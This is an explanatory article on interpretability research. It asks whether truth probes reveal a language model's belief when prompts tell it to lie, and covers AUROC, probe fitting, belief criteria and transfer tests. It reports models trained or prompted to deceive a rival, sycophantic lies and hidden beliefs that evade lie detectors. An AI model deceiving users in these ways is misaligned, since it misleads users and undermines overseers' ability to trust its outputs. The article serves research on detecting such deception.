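# Has the Model's Belief Changed, or Only What It Says? How Interpretability Experiments Can Tell

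## Truth probes and how a prompt can reverse them

A language model such as Llama or Gemma can output a false sentence because it has no better information, or because it has the right information but something in the prompt calls for a different answer. The text alone often doesn't show which. To try to tell, researchers use a truth probe, a small classifier that turns the model's internal numbers while it processes a statement into a score. This score, called the truth readout, is meant to show whether the model represents the statement as true.

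A truth probe's readout can depend on the prompt. When asked whether the sentence "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" is true, a compliant model outputs TRUE if instructed to answer honestly and FALSE if instructed to answer falsely. Some probes reverse too, rating the sentence as true under the honest prompt and false under the other. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, found a near-total reversal of this kind in several models that were instructed to deceive one of two speakers.

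### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a list of numbers, called a vector. Each vector passes through a series of layers. Each layer computes an update from that vector and the vectors of earlier tokens, then adds the update to the vector. The running total is called the residual stream. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a common test model in this research, has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token, so a ten-token sentence produces 320 vectors, one per token per layer. These vectors are called activations. After the last layer, an output matrix converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

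Information in this grid flows only forward through the text, so the activation at "Japan" can reflect the text before it but not the text after it. Because layers add to the stream, something an early layer computed about Tokyo can still be there when later layers add information about the answer.

### Fitting a probe

A linear probe amounts to one direction in the space of activations. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, follow the usual recipe. They pick a layer and a token position, run about a thousand statements with known labels through the model, record the activation for each one and subtract the average μ. Then they fit a logistic regression, which gives an activation h the probability

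p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Fitting adjusts the vector w until these probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. The fitted w is the truth direction for that layer, position and context.

Difference in means is simpler. It subtracts the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones and uses the result as w. Suppose activations had only two numbers, with averages of (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 1) for false ones. Then w is (2, 0) and the overall average is (2, 1). If the Tokyo sentence has the activation (2.8, 0.4), its centred activation is (0.8, −0.6) and its raw score is 1.6. σ turns that score into about 0.83, which is the probe's only output for the statement.

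Logistic regression and difference in means can find different directions even when they classify equally well. Marks and Tegmark (2023) explain why in *The Geometry of Truth*. If the model encodes another feature, such as how famous a city is, along a direction that partly overlaps with the truth direction, logistic regression tilts w to cancel the interference, because that separates the labels more cleanly. Difference in means still points from the average false statement to the average true one. The tilt doesn't harm classification, but it matters a good deal when researchers shift activations along the direction to see how the model responds.

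In both cases the labels come from the researcher's knowledge of geography. Fitting the probe finds whatever pattern in the activations matches those labels, and that pattern may represent something other than truth.

### Where to read the activation

Marks and Tegmark chose where to fit their probes by activation patching, which means replacing part of one run's activations with those of another run and measuring how the output changes. They gave LLaMA-2-13B two worked examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". Then they swapped in, one at a time, activations from a run with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". The swap moved the model towards TRUE at the name of the city, at the end of the statement and its full stop, and at the final position, just before the answer. At the final position, the output matrix already turned the activations into words like "true".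 The activations at the end of the statement looked more like a summary of the whole claim, so they fitted their probes there. Moving even one token back, from the full stop to the last word, made some difference, because the activations there sometimes grouped by the word itself, with statements ending in "China" in one cluster whether or not they were true.

The choice of position matters even more when the prompt includes an instruction to lie. If the instruction comes after the Tokyo sentence, the activation at the full stop is the same under both prompts, so a probe's readout there cannot reverse, whatever the model then outputs. If the instruction comes first, the readout can reverse. At the last token before the answer, where Jayabahu reads, the activation must carry information about the coming answer, because the next-token probabilities are computed from it. It may also carry the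 fact about Tokyo. On the answer token itself, the residual stream starts from the word FALSE, so a probe can pick up the word itself. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) scores the average over the relevant tokens of the model's output, which mixes several positions. A report that "the probe reversed" is therefore incomplete unless it gives the layer and position.

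### Scoring a probe with AUROC

Nearly all of this work grades probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If every true item is paired with every false item, AUROC is the share of pairs in which the true item has the higher score, with ties counting as half. Here are invented scores for two true and two false statements, which make four such pairs.

| Statement | Honest prompt | Lying prompt | Uninformative probe |
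|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo is in Japan (true) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Paris is in France (true) | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Chicago is in Canada (false) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Hanoi is in Poland (false) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| AUROC | 4/4 = 1.0 | 0/4 = 0.0 | 2/4 = 0.5 |

A score with an AUROC of 0.5 ranks true items above false ones no better than chance. A score with an AUROC of 0.0 ranks every false item above every true one, so multiplying it by −1 gives a perfect ranking. In general, as Jayabahu points out, reversing a score with an AUROC of a gives 1 − a on the same labels. Anything below 0.5 counts as a reversed readout, and a value near 0 means that the activations separate true from false very well but the scores have the wrong sign.

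To use a reversed probe as a lie detector, the operator has to know which prompts reverse it and flip the sign for those. Pooling the honest and lying columns of the table gives an AUROC of exactly 0.5, so a probe that separates true from false statements perfectly in each context looks worthless. AUROC also doesn't depend on the absolute level of the scores. A prompt that lowers every score by the same amount leaves the AUROC unchanged, even if a fixed cut-off at 0.5 now classifies every statement as false.

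### Frozen, refitted and mixed-fit probes

Everything above assumes one context. With two, it matters a great deal which one supplies the data for fitting the probe. Researchers fit a frozen probe in one context, typically the honest one, and apply it unchanged elsewhere. A refitted probe is fitted again in each context, which gives a new w each time. A mixed-fit probe has a single w, fitted on data from both kinds of context together. Its labels always follow the truth, so the Tokyo sentence is labeled true even where the prompt calls for the answer FALSE.

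A frozen probe tests whether the direction from the honest context still ranks statements correctly under the lying prompt, while a refitted probe tests whether any direction does. The second test is weak because a model that fully complies with the lying prompt answers FALSE to every true statement, so a probe could succeed by detecting the upcoming answer and reversing it. The mixed fit rules out this particular shortcut, since the upcoming answer matches the label on half the data and contradicts it on the other half.

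### The original case for a truth direction

Marks and Tegmark started from problems with earlier probes rather than from deception. Those probes had failed on simple changes to a statement, such as adding the word "not", and critics suspected that they tracked something other than truth. So Marks and Tegmark built sets of short, uncontroversial statements about cities, Spanish vocabulary and the sizes of numbers. They based their argument on plots of the model's internal activations, tests of whether a probe trained on one set worked on another, and experiments that changed the activations directly.

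The pictures came from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, without using labels. In LLaMA-2-13B and 70B, true and false statements separated along the top two such directions. But different kinds of statements did not always separate in the same direction. In the 13B model, "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" separated in opposite directions, while in the 70B model they separated in the same direction.

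To test transfer, the researchers fitted probes to one topic and scored them on another. In the two larger models, probes fitted to number comparisons classified Spanish translations with more than 95% accuracy. The researchers also checked whether the probes were only detecting probable text. Negated sentences can be probable but false. For example, the 70B model rates "France" as the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in". Probes fitted to likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets of this kind, so probability alone cannot explain the truth probes' results.

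The intervention added the truth direction to the activations of false statements, or subtracted it from those of true ones. On Marks and Tegmark's scale, 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labels a false statement TRUE as confidently as it labels a true one. In the 13B model, a difference-in-means direction from city sentences and their negations scored 0.85, and the logistic regression direction from the same data scored 0.33. This is the strongest of the three lines of evidence, but a difference-in-means direction from text that was merely likely or unlikely scored 0.70, which Marks and Tegmark could not fully explain. Truth and probability correlate at 0.95 on the Spanish test sentences, which probably explains part of that score.

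They studied whether statements are factually correct and excluded compliance with instructions, giving the example of a request to answer a question incorrectly. Their original claim therefore did not cover the Tokyo sentence under a lying prompt.

### Limits found since

Poulis and colleagues tested the same kind of city sentence at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found a reversal that involves no lying. A probe fitted on plain sentences ranks plain sentences almost perfectly from about layer 8. But in layers 4 to 10, it scores an AUROC near 0 when applied without refitting to sentences with "not". A natural reading is that early layers register something like "this city and this country belong together", which is a sign of truth in "Tokyo is in Japan" and of falsehood in "Tokyo is not in Japan". The reversal disappears by the middle layers, so a reversed readout can come from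 reading too early in the model. Negation is also why some researchers describe truth with a two-dimensional subspace.

Harder statements weaken the probe's signal rather than reversing it. Poulis and colleagues asked for truth judgements on claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany". A probe trained and tested on that task reaches an AUROC of about 1.0 when the list has two cities and about 0.75 when it has five. Most of the drop occurs when the third city is added. AUROC declines similarly on arithmetic as the number of operations grows.

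Their result on prompt templates bears most directly on prompts that tell a model to lie. They compared bare statements with the same statements placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". The truth directions from the two templates had little geometric similarity. Probes trained on bare statements often did poorly on the question format, though their accuracy on the simplest facts recovered after a few layers. The question format also moves the position where the probe reads activations from the end of the statement to the end of "Answer:". That move alone probably doesn't explain the change, because replacing the question with four random words while keeping "Answer:" left the layer-by-layer pattern close to that of bare statements. If asking whether a statement is correct can change the truth direction, an instruction to lie presumably can too.

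Ying and colleagues tested truth probes on cases closer to deception. In Llama-3.3-70B, the probes transferred well between five kinds of truth, from definitions to ethics, but their AUROC dropped to about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model gives up its earlier answer to match the user's. They did equally badly when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. A probe fitted on those pretend-dishonesty prompts scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, below the 0.5 expected by chance, so its ranking was partly reversed. Because the user had asked for false statements, the labels in that dataset count a true statement as the lie, and some of the reversal may come from the labelling rather than the model. A probe fitted on all the datasets together did well on all of them. Some readouts do not reverse under an instruction to deceive. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports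 that a truth direction at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B separates true from false statements under deceptive instructions with an AUROC of 0.98.

*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) compared probes and answers across 21 models, but tested them in different ways. When 100 statements about invented places or words preceded a question, models often stopped endorsing true statements that they had endorsed before, in many conditions more than half of them. The corresponding rates for probes stayed below 0.02 for cities, 0.04 for medicine and 0.08 for word definitions. These rates came from refitting the probe with the invented statements relabelled as true, using activations from statements without the added context. They show that the boundary between true and false is robust to relabelling. They are not direct evidence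 that beliefs stay the same while answers change, because the probes were not tested on activations produced after the 100 statements.

When the probe's readout for the Tokyo sentence falls from 0.9 to 0.1 under the lying prompt, the model may have changed its belief, the probe may be detecting the answer the model is preparing to give, or the model may now represent the same fact along a different direction. Any of these can push the AUROC below 0.5, and we can't tell which one did from the score alone.

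## Three explanations of a reversed readout

The three explanations are easier to compare as equations, which need three variables. The belief variable b is +1 if the model believes a statement is true, −1 if it believes the statement is false, and somewhere in between if it is unsure. The instruction variable p is +1 if the context calls for the true answer and −1 if it calls for the opposite. The answer variable s is +1 if the model is preparing to answer TRUE and −1 if it is preparing to answer FALSE.

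In a task with only two possible answers, a fully compliant model has s = p × b. For the Tokyo sentence, b = +1, so the lying prompt (p = −1) gives s = −1 and the model outputs FALSE. For "The city of Chicago is in Canada", b = −1, so the same prompt gives s = +1 and the model outputs TRUE.

Any two of these signs determine the third, so someone who knows the prompt p and a compliant model's answer s can work out b. A linear probe can't combine p and s this way because, as Jayabahu points out, truth is the "exclusive or" of the instruction and the answer, which no weighted sum of the two can reproduce. A linear probe that reads b correctly under both prompts must therefore use something besides separate representations of p and s.

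Trials where a model fails to comply are useful because p and s differ. *Representations in Motion* (2026) tracks how activations move through the layers under honest and lying instructions. One of the directions it defines is the difference between the average activation on successful lies and the average on failed ones. The model was instructed to lie (p = −1) in every trial in that comparison, so the direction can't simply reflect the instruction.

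### Three equations and one pair of scores

Let h be the activation for one item at a fixed layer and position, after subtracting the average. The vectors u, v and w are directions in activation space.

- Separate answer: h = bu + sv. The prompt leaves b alone and reverses s.
- Rotated direction: h = bw. The prompt leaves b alone and changes w.
- Revised belief: h = b(u + v). The prompt changes b, and the answer follows from the new b.

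The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose activations have only two components, with u = (1, 0) and v = (0, 2). A researcher fits a probe under the honest prompt and gets the direction u + v = (1, 2). Under that prompt s equals b, and all three equations give the Tokyo sentence the activation (1, 2). The probe's raw score is 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. The researcher then switches to the lying prompt without refitting the probe.

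| Explanation | What the lying prompt changes | Activation for the Tokyo sentence | Frozen-probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate answer | s falls from +1 to −1 | (1, −2) | 1 − 4 = −3 |
| Rotated direction | w turns from (1, 2) to (1, −2) | (1, −2) | 1 − 4 = −3 |
| Revised belief | b falls from +1 to −0.6 | (−0.6, −1.2) | −0.6 − 2.4 = −3 |

The score falls from +5 to −3 in every row. For the Chicago sentence, all the signs are opposite, so its score rises from −5 to +3. The AUROC on these two items therefore falls from 1 to 0 whichever explanation is right.

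On the separate-answer explanation, the belief component contributes +1 under both prompts, but the answer component changes from +4 to −4 and outweighs it. A probe that read only u would still score the Tokyo sentence above the Chicago sentence. The frozen probe also reads v because there was no reason in the honest data to leave it out.

On the rotated-direction explanation, w keeps its length of √5 and turns by about 127 degrees, since the cosine of the angle between (1, 2) and (1, −2) is −3/5. The frozen score is 5 times that cosine, so a turn of less than 90 degrees only weakens the readout, and a larger one reverses it. We can't see a turn in a single activation, because w is the direction along which many items separate. The rotating directions in *Representations in Motion* are likewise differences between group averages, so they describe a class of prompts rather than any single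 run.

According to the revised-belief explanation, the model now leans towards thinking that Tokyo is not in Japan, and the whole activation has changed sign and shrunk. If the activation contained nothing else, every direction that ranked the items correctly under the honest prompt would rank them in reverse under the lying prompt.

The separate-answer and rotated-direction explanations give exactly the same activation here, and this doesn't depend on the particular numbers chosen. The second component encodes the coming answer under the first explanation, but is part of how the model encodes the fact under the second. The rotation can also leave the plane of u and v. With a third component, w could turn to (−0.6, −1.2, 1.79), which is also √5 long and 127 degrees from the probe. A researcher who looked only at the first two components would then see the activation that a revised belief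 produces.

The equations leave out a lot. For example, the instruction probably has its own effect, but this would add the same vector to every item under a given prompt, so the AUROC would not change.

The explanations can also combine. If b drops to 0.2 and the model prepares its answer less strongly, with s at −0.8, the score is again 0.2 − 3.2 = −3. The explanation may also differ between items. For example, the model's belief about an obscure mining town may change, while only its answer about Tokyo does. Or the explanation may differ between layers, if middle layers mostly carry b and late layers mostly carry s.

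Two of Jayabahu's models provide a small check on the separate-answer equation. The experiments use a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. After reinforcement learning, these two models each gave every rival the same answer, whatever the bit was. When s is constant, the equation predicts that the v component shifts every score equally and b alone determines the ranking, so a probe fitted on ally conversations shouldn't reverse on rival ones. The probes didn't reverse, and their AUROCs were 0.82 and 0.97. For a model from the same Llama base that learned to lie reliably to rivals, the AUROC was 0.06. These results fit the equation, but two cases are weak evidence, since Jayabahu also found that the rate of deception does not predict the readout across models in general.

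### What would count as a changed belief

So far b has meant whatever the model takes to be true, which isn't yet testable. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) try to make it testable in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. They look for an internal mechanism by which a model tags a sentence as true or false and uses the tag, along with other information, to determine its output. They propose four criteria for calling such a representation belief-like, each a matter of degree: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

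To be accurate, the representation has to be mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer. Accuracy is required because, if beliefs help explain why models perform well, many of them must be true. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable given the training text, but reasonableness is much harder to test than truth.

Coherence requires the model's tags to be consistent across rewordings and logically related sentences. If the model tags "Tokyo is in Japan" as true, it should tag "Tokyo is not in Japan" as false, and its tags should stay consistent when the claim is joined to others with "and". If the tags come in degrees, they should roughly obey the rules of probability.

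Uniformity means that the same way of decoding works across subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein add in a footnote that if a model stores truth along one dimension but flips the sign for some subjects, that counts as a different decoding scheme. They are discussing subjects rather than instructions, but the point also applies to the rotated-direction explanation. A truth direction that turned with every new prompt would be less belief-like by this standard, even if the model still tracked every fact. But they also call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, so if researchers could predict where the direction goes, a method that followed it would count as uniform.

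The use criterion matters most for prompts that tell a model to lie. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple into the rain. If pushing its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false makes it recommend the newspaper, that is evidence that the model uses the representation as a belief. They also note that a model needs true beliefs both to be honest and to deceive well. In s = p × b, a compliant model uses b on every trial, including those where its answer contradicts b.

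Intervening along a direction can also affect more than truth. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), which pools validity criteria from several earlier papers, gives the example of a manipulation that should make the word "no" more likely but makes "elephant" more likely instead.

By these standards, an experiment must show two things to establish that the model has revised its belief about Tokyo. The same representation that tagged the sentence as true must now tag it as false, along with its rewordings and obvious consequences, and the model must use the new tag in producing its outputs. A negative score alone doesn't establish both.

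The criteria came from failures that the same two philosophers, Levinstein and Herrmann, had found a year earlier in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). They rebuilt two existing kinds of probe on LLaMA 30B. The first, a small neural network trained on labelled true and false sentences, classified scientific facts with 81 to 83% accuracy, depending on the layer. On negated versions of such sentences, like "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37 and 41%. Adding the unnegated facts and 550 negated sentences about companies to the training data raised it only to between 53 and 60%. So a probe can be accurate on the kind of data it was trained on without being coherent.

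The other probe had the opposite problem. It was trained with contrast-consistent search, a method from Burns and colleagues that uses no truth labels and instead favors confident scores that add up to 1 for a sentence and its negation. The rebuilt probes met this condition well but classified sentences as true or false with 50 to 57% accuracy, close to guessing. At two of the three layers, they had learned to detect negation. Their scores there averaged 0.97 and 0.99 for sentences without a "not" and about 0.04 and 0.01 for sentences with one.

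A better training set might fix these particular failures, and later truth probes handle negation better. Levinstein and Herrmann's conceptual argument is harder to answer. If P is the probability that a sentence is true and commonly believed, then the probability that it is false or not commonly believed is 1 − P. The same holds for any other property in place of "commonly believed", so consistent scores can't distinguish truth from truth combined with another property.

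They also warn against treating a probe's output as the model's own degree of belief. Imagine an investor whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The investor can forecast well by reversing the uncle's predictions, but those forecasts aren't the uncle's beliefs, and the uncle still buys shares according to his own. A probe is in the investor's position because it is fitted to match the labels by whatever means work. For the same reason, a b of −0.6 is a quantity in an equation, and we can't assume that any probe score measures it.

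### A correction, a supposition and Aristotle

Even if researchers could apply all four criteria, some cases would remain hard to classify.

Suppose a model's training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup. Early in 2023, a user asks it whether France are the reigning world champions and includes a match report of the final in the prompt. The model should change its mind. Herrmann and Levinstein describe the standard Bayesian rule for this, conditionalization, under which the new degree of belief is the old one conditional on what the model has learned. If the model starts out 99% confident that France are champions, its b is 0.98 on a scale where b = 2 × probability − 1. For b to fall to −0.6, a probability of 20%, the match report must be about 400 times as likely to appear if France are no longer champions as if they still are. A detailed report could easily meet that requirement.

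An instruction to lie about Tokyo, by contrast, gives the model no evidence about where Tokyo is, because someone who wants a false answer is about as likely to write it whether Tokyo is in Japan or not, so it shouldn't move b at all. A user who insists that Tokyo is in China gives the model some evidence, but not much against a fact this well known. A revised belief is therefore less plausible from the start after a bare instruction than after a correction. It is still possible, because nothing guarantees that a model updates sensibly, and Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a belief-like representation has to be stable over time. If the researcher still labels "France are the reigning world champions" as true after the correction, the readout reverses because the labels are out of date.

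Suppositions are harder to distinguish from changes in belief. A user writes, "Suppose Tokyo were in China. Which currency would a visitor need there?" and the model answers that the visitor would need yuan. The model may keep reasoning from the claim consistently over many further questions, so the representation behind its answers could be coherent and in use. Yet most people wouldn't say that the model now believes Tokyo is in China. Herrmann and Levinstein list "sentence is true at world w", where w is some possible world, among the structures that are coherent but aren't belief. A truth probe that picked up truth in the world under discussion would reverse its readout here.

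We can write this as h = bu + cv, where c is what holds under the supposition. This has the same form as the separate-answer equation, but c is a premise rather than an answer, so the model can draw any number of later conclusions from it. Follow-up questions that stay inside the supposition therefore can't distinguish it from a revised belief. Questions that need both b and c work better, such as how much longer the flight from Tokyo to Osaka would be if Tokyo were in China. To answer, the model has to use both Tokyo's supposed location and its real one. Asking whether the change is permanent wouldn't help, because a standard model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. A belief revised because of a prompt disappears with that prompt, just as a supposition does.

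The third case comes from *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026). A model that says the Earth orbits the Sun can assert the opposite when playing Aristotle. It is giving Aristotle's sincere answers, which are wrong about the solar system and right about Athens being in Greece, so "answer falsely" describes the prompt poorly. The value of p therefore depends on the item rather than on the whole prompt, and is −1 for the Sun and +1 for Athens. If a probe's output tracks Aristotle's views and he is wrong about half of the true and half of the false test statements, its AUROC is about 0.5. The readout then looks uninformative, although the probe has reversed perfectly on half of the items.

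There are at least two candidates for b, what the model takes to be true and what it takes Aristotle to think. If the model keeps both, playing Aristotle resembles a supposition. If the role removes or overwrites the modern view, the belief has changed. Sturgeon and colleagues found that prompting a model to play historical figures changed what it said but had little effect on its truth representation. However, in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) found that many lie detectors fail to flag the falsehoods of characters whose beliefs contradict reality.

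The same question arises in long conversations. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a model can represent a piece of information as factual at the beginning and as non-factual at the end, or the reverse, while its representation of generic information mostly stays the same. The paper suggests that the conversation cues the model to play a particular role, although the change looks like a revised belief.

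### Whether "belief" is the right word

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that a dialogue model produces what a character who fits the conversation so far would plausibly say. On their view, the helpful assistant and Aristotle are both such characters, and neither is the model's own voice. They describe this as role-play "all the way down", with no real belief behind the role.

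They compare this to a game of twenty questions in which the model thinks of an object and answers yes or no. If the user asks at the end what the object was and regenerates the answer several times, the model sometimes names different objects, all consistent with its earlier answers. This couldn't happen if it had settled on one object at the start. They argue that a model similarly keeps open a range of characters that fit the text instead of committing to one. On this view, when the prompt switches from the assistant to Aristotle, Aristotle's beliefs replace the assistant's, and there is no underlying belief to hide or revise.

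But Shanahan and colleagues do distinguish between kinds of falsehood, and they think behaviour can reveal which kind a model is producing. A model that is making things up gives varied answers when the user regenerates the response. A model that is playing an honest character but has incorrect information in its weights gives much the same wrong answer every time. A model playing a deceiver may also be consistent with any one listener, but its story changes with what the listener knows. For example, a model playing a dishonest car dealer should misstate the car's age to a buyer who knows only the mileage, and the mileage to a buyer who knows only the age.

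The second of these cases depends on information in the weights that can be right or wrong whatever character the model is playing, which is close to b. So their view casts doubt on the word "belief" more than on the variable, and it also leaves open whether the information about Tokyo stays in place under a lying prompt. They mainly discuss base models, before any fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, and say it is unclear how well the role-play picture holds up afterwards. But many truth-probe experiments use models tuned to follow instructions.

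Most experimenters avoid the philosophical question by defining "belief" operationally. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) tested whether models stayed consistent when one claim entailed another, and whether they treated unrelated claims as independent. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which measures honesty separately from accuracy, looks for an answer that a model gives consistently across related questions. It finds that larger models pass its consistency checks more often. Sturgeon and colleagues use "belief" to mean a combination of what truth probes show and how a model defends a claim and reasons from it. They say explicitly that they aren't claiming models literally hold beliefs.

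Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ask whether a single hidden variable, inferred from a model's outputs, predicts how the model will respond to new prompts. They find that this works well for highly capable models. Their approach suits this problem because one b might predict a model's answers under both honest and lying instructions once the observer accounts for p. But it needs a range of questions, because a model that believes the Tokyo sentence and lies gives the same answer as one that disbelieves it and is honest, since (−1) × (+1) = (+1) × (−1).

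An operational definition can also favour one instrument over another. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs and verified those beliefs in the models' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Detectors based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on prompted lies. A judge that read the chain of thought did best, with balanced accuracy of 0.82. Cooney attributes that result partly to the verification, which favoured beliefs that show up in the chain of thought.

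Some critics think no definition will help. Levinstein and Herrmann quote Emily Bender and colleagues, who in 2021 called a language model a "stochastic parrot" that strings words together by probability, without reference to meaning. They also quote Shanahan, who argued in an earlier paper that a bare model only predicts sequences of words and has no notion of truth.

Levinstein and Herrmann reply that these arguments confuse a system's purpose with how it achieves that purpose. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and they ended up tracking the truth about many things because that was useful. Tracking the truth may similarly help a model predict text. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Philosophy of AI*, argue that models represent the world and respond to three challenges, including the stochastic-parrot argument and the argument that memorization and shallow shortcuts fully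 explain what models do. This answers the claim that models can't, in principle, have beliefs, but it doesn't show that any particular model has them. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that if no representation meets their criteria, talk of belief won't be very useful.

### Probes that never tracked truth

All three explanations assume that the probe read b correctly at least under the honest prompt, but it may not have. Researchers have to train a truth probe on sentences they can label with confidence, and the true ones have other properties in common. Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that a probe could track instead of truth and do just as well on this data, such as being true and easy to verify online, being true and socially acceptable to assert, or being accepted by the scientific community. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple statements generalized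 well to logical variations and question answering, but concludes that they probably capture an overlap between facts and widely accepted beliefs.

Likelihood is a more worrying explanation when the prompt calls for lies. The model is then more likely to output "Tokyo is in China" than "Tokyo is in Japan", so a probe that tracked likelihood could reverse on the model's own output without any change in b. A probe that tracked coherence, in the everyday sense of how well a sentence fits the text before it, could also reverse, since geocentric claims fit a conversation with Aristotle. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track either property. Marks and Tegmark's evidence against likelihood came from plain statements, not from prompts that make falsehoods likely.

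A probe may also have learned the expected answer. In honest contexts, the true answer and the expected answer are the same on every item, so fitting a probe to one label is the same as fitting it to the other. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. In a two-answer task, the labels are exact opposites under the lying prompt, so an AUROC of 0.1 for truth is also an AUROC of 0.9 for the expected answer. Neither the honest data nor the score determines whether the probe learned the truth or the expected answer.

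Researchers can rule out such candidates one at a time by testing statements that are true but lack the other property, or have it but are false. Von Klinski and colleagues want training data to include such statements too. Levinstein and Herrmann see this as difficult because labels require settled facts, and settled facts will always share some other property.

This objection is easy to confuse with the separate-answer explanation, since in both cases the probe responds to the coming answer. But the separate-answer explanation also includes the claim that the lying prompt leaves b unchanged. In the numerical example, a probe that had learned v alone would score the Tokyo sentence at +4 under the honest prompt and −4 under the lying one, whether or not the activation contained any trace of b.

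## Testing a probe under a prompt it was not trained on

In a transfer test, a researcher trains a probe on honest prompts and then, without retraining it, applies it under prompts that call for false answers. The probe's ranking of the statements should hold if it learned to detect truth, and reverse if it learned to predict the answer the model is about to give. A ranking that holds is quite informative, but a reversal is much weaker evidence than it seems.

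### The steps of the test

After fitting the probe, the researcher checks it on held-out statements under the honest prompt, since a probe that fails there isn't worth testing elsewhere. The researcher then runs statements through the model under the lying prompt, scores their activations with the frozen probe, and computes the AUROC against the statements' truth labels.

The researcher also needs the model's answers on the same trials. If the model ignored the instruction to lie, s never reversed, so a probe that still ranks the statements correctly has barely been tested.

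### Why honest data can't settle what the probe reads

Under the honest prompt, a statement's truth label always matches the answer the prompt prescribes, so a probe trained on one is also trained on the other. Adding more statements under that prompt wouldn't show which of the two the probe tracks, and neither would perfect accuracy on held-out statements under the same prompt.

Jayabahu derives an exact consequence of this aliasing. Let f be the probe's score, and pick a true statement T and a false statement F at random under the lying prompt. The AUROC for truth is

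A(truth) = P(f(T) > f(F)) + ½ P(f(T) = f(F)).

The lying prompt prescribes TRUE for F and FALSE for T. Scored as a detector of the prescribed answer, the same probe gets

A(answer) = P(f(F) > f(T)) + ½ P(f(F) = f(T)).

Either T scores higher, F scores higher or they tie, so the probabilities add up to 1, and

A(truth) + A(answer) = 1.

Jayabahu computed both AUROCs for 751 combinations of experiment and layer, and the largest deviation from the identity was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is rounding error. This only checks the code, because the identity follows from the labels and would hold for any model.

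The identity holds only for tasks with two possible answers. If the question were which country Tokyo is in, a lying model could name any of many wrong countries, so the truth would have no single opposite. The identity also concerns the answer the prompt prescribes, which differs from the model's actual answer whenever the model disobeys or makes a mistake.

### What each result rules out

Mixed fitting avoids the ambiguity by including examples on which the two labels differ. In the invented activations from the previous section, under the separate-answer explanation, the Tokyo sentence is at (1, 2) with the honest prompt and (1, −2) with the lying prompt, and the Chicago sentence is at the negatives of these. Averaged over both prompts, Tokyo is at (1, 0) and Chicago at (−1, 0), so difference in means gives w = (2, 0). The answer component cancels out, so Tokyo scores +2 under either prompt.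 The activations in this example are the same under the rotated-direction explanation, so the same probe works there too.

If the prompt revised the belief, the Tokyo activation goes from (1, 2) to (−0.6, −1.2). Difference in means now gives w = (0.4, 0.8), and Tokyo scores +2 under the honest prompt but −1.2 under the lying one. No other w would give both activations a positive score, because they point in exactly opposite directions.

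Assuming that the model complied with the lying prompt, the possible results and their implications are as follows.

| Result under the lying prompt | Rules out | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe still ranks correctly | That the probe mainly reads the answer, that its direction turned by more than 90 degrees, and that the prompt reversed what it reads | Whether it reads belief or something that accompanies it, and whether the model uses it |
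| Frozen probe reverses | That the probe tracks truth under both prompts, and that no truth-related information is left | All three explanations |
| Frozen probe is near 0.5 | That the probe tracks truth under both prompts | Lost information, a turn of about 90 degrees, or truth and answer components that cancel |
| Probe refitted on lying prompts succeeds | That no truth-related information is left | All three explanations, since the coming answer is enough |
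| Mixed-fit probe succeeds under both prompts | That the probe reads only the instruction and the answer, and that a revised belief is the only trace of the item's truth | A separate answer, a rotated direction, or a stored copy of the fact |
| Mixed-fit probe fails | Very little | A revised belief, a turn close to 180 degrees, or too few examples |

Each row applies only to the layer and position tested. The same model can give the first result at a middle layer and the second at the final layer.

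### Alice and Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues ran an earlier form of the transfer test in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023). They wrote 12 sets of questions with two possible answers and fine-tuned eight base models on each set separately, producing 96 models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob.

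Bob follows his own rules rather than simply reversing Alice's answers. In the addition problems, he accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. He places a city in the Northern hemisphere if its longitude is above zero, so he is right about Tokyo and wrong about Chicago. Because Alice and Bob often agree, Mallen and colleagues computed AUROC for their main comparison only on questions where their answers differ. The labels on those questions are opposites, so a score of 1 means the probe fully agrees with Alice and 0 means it fully agrees with Bob.

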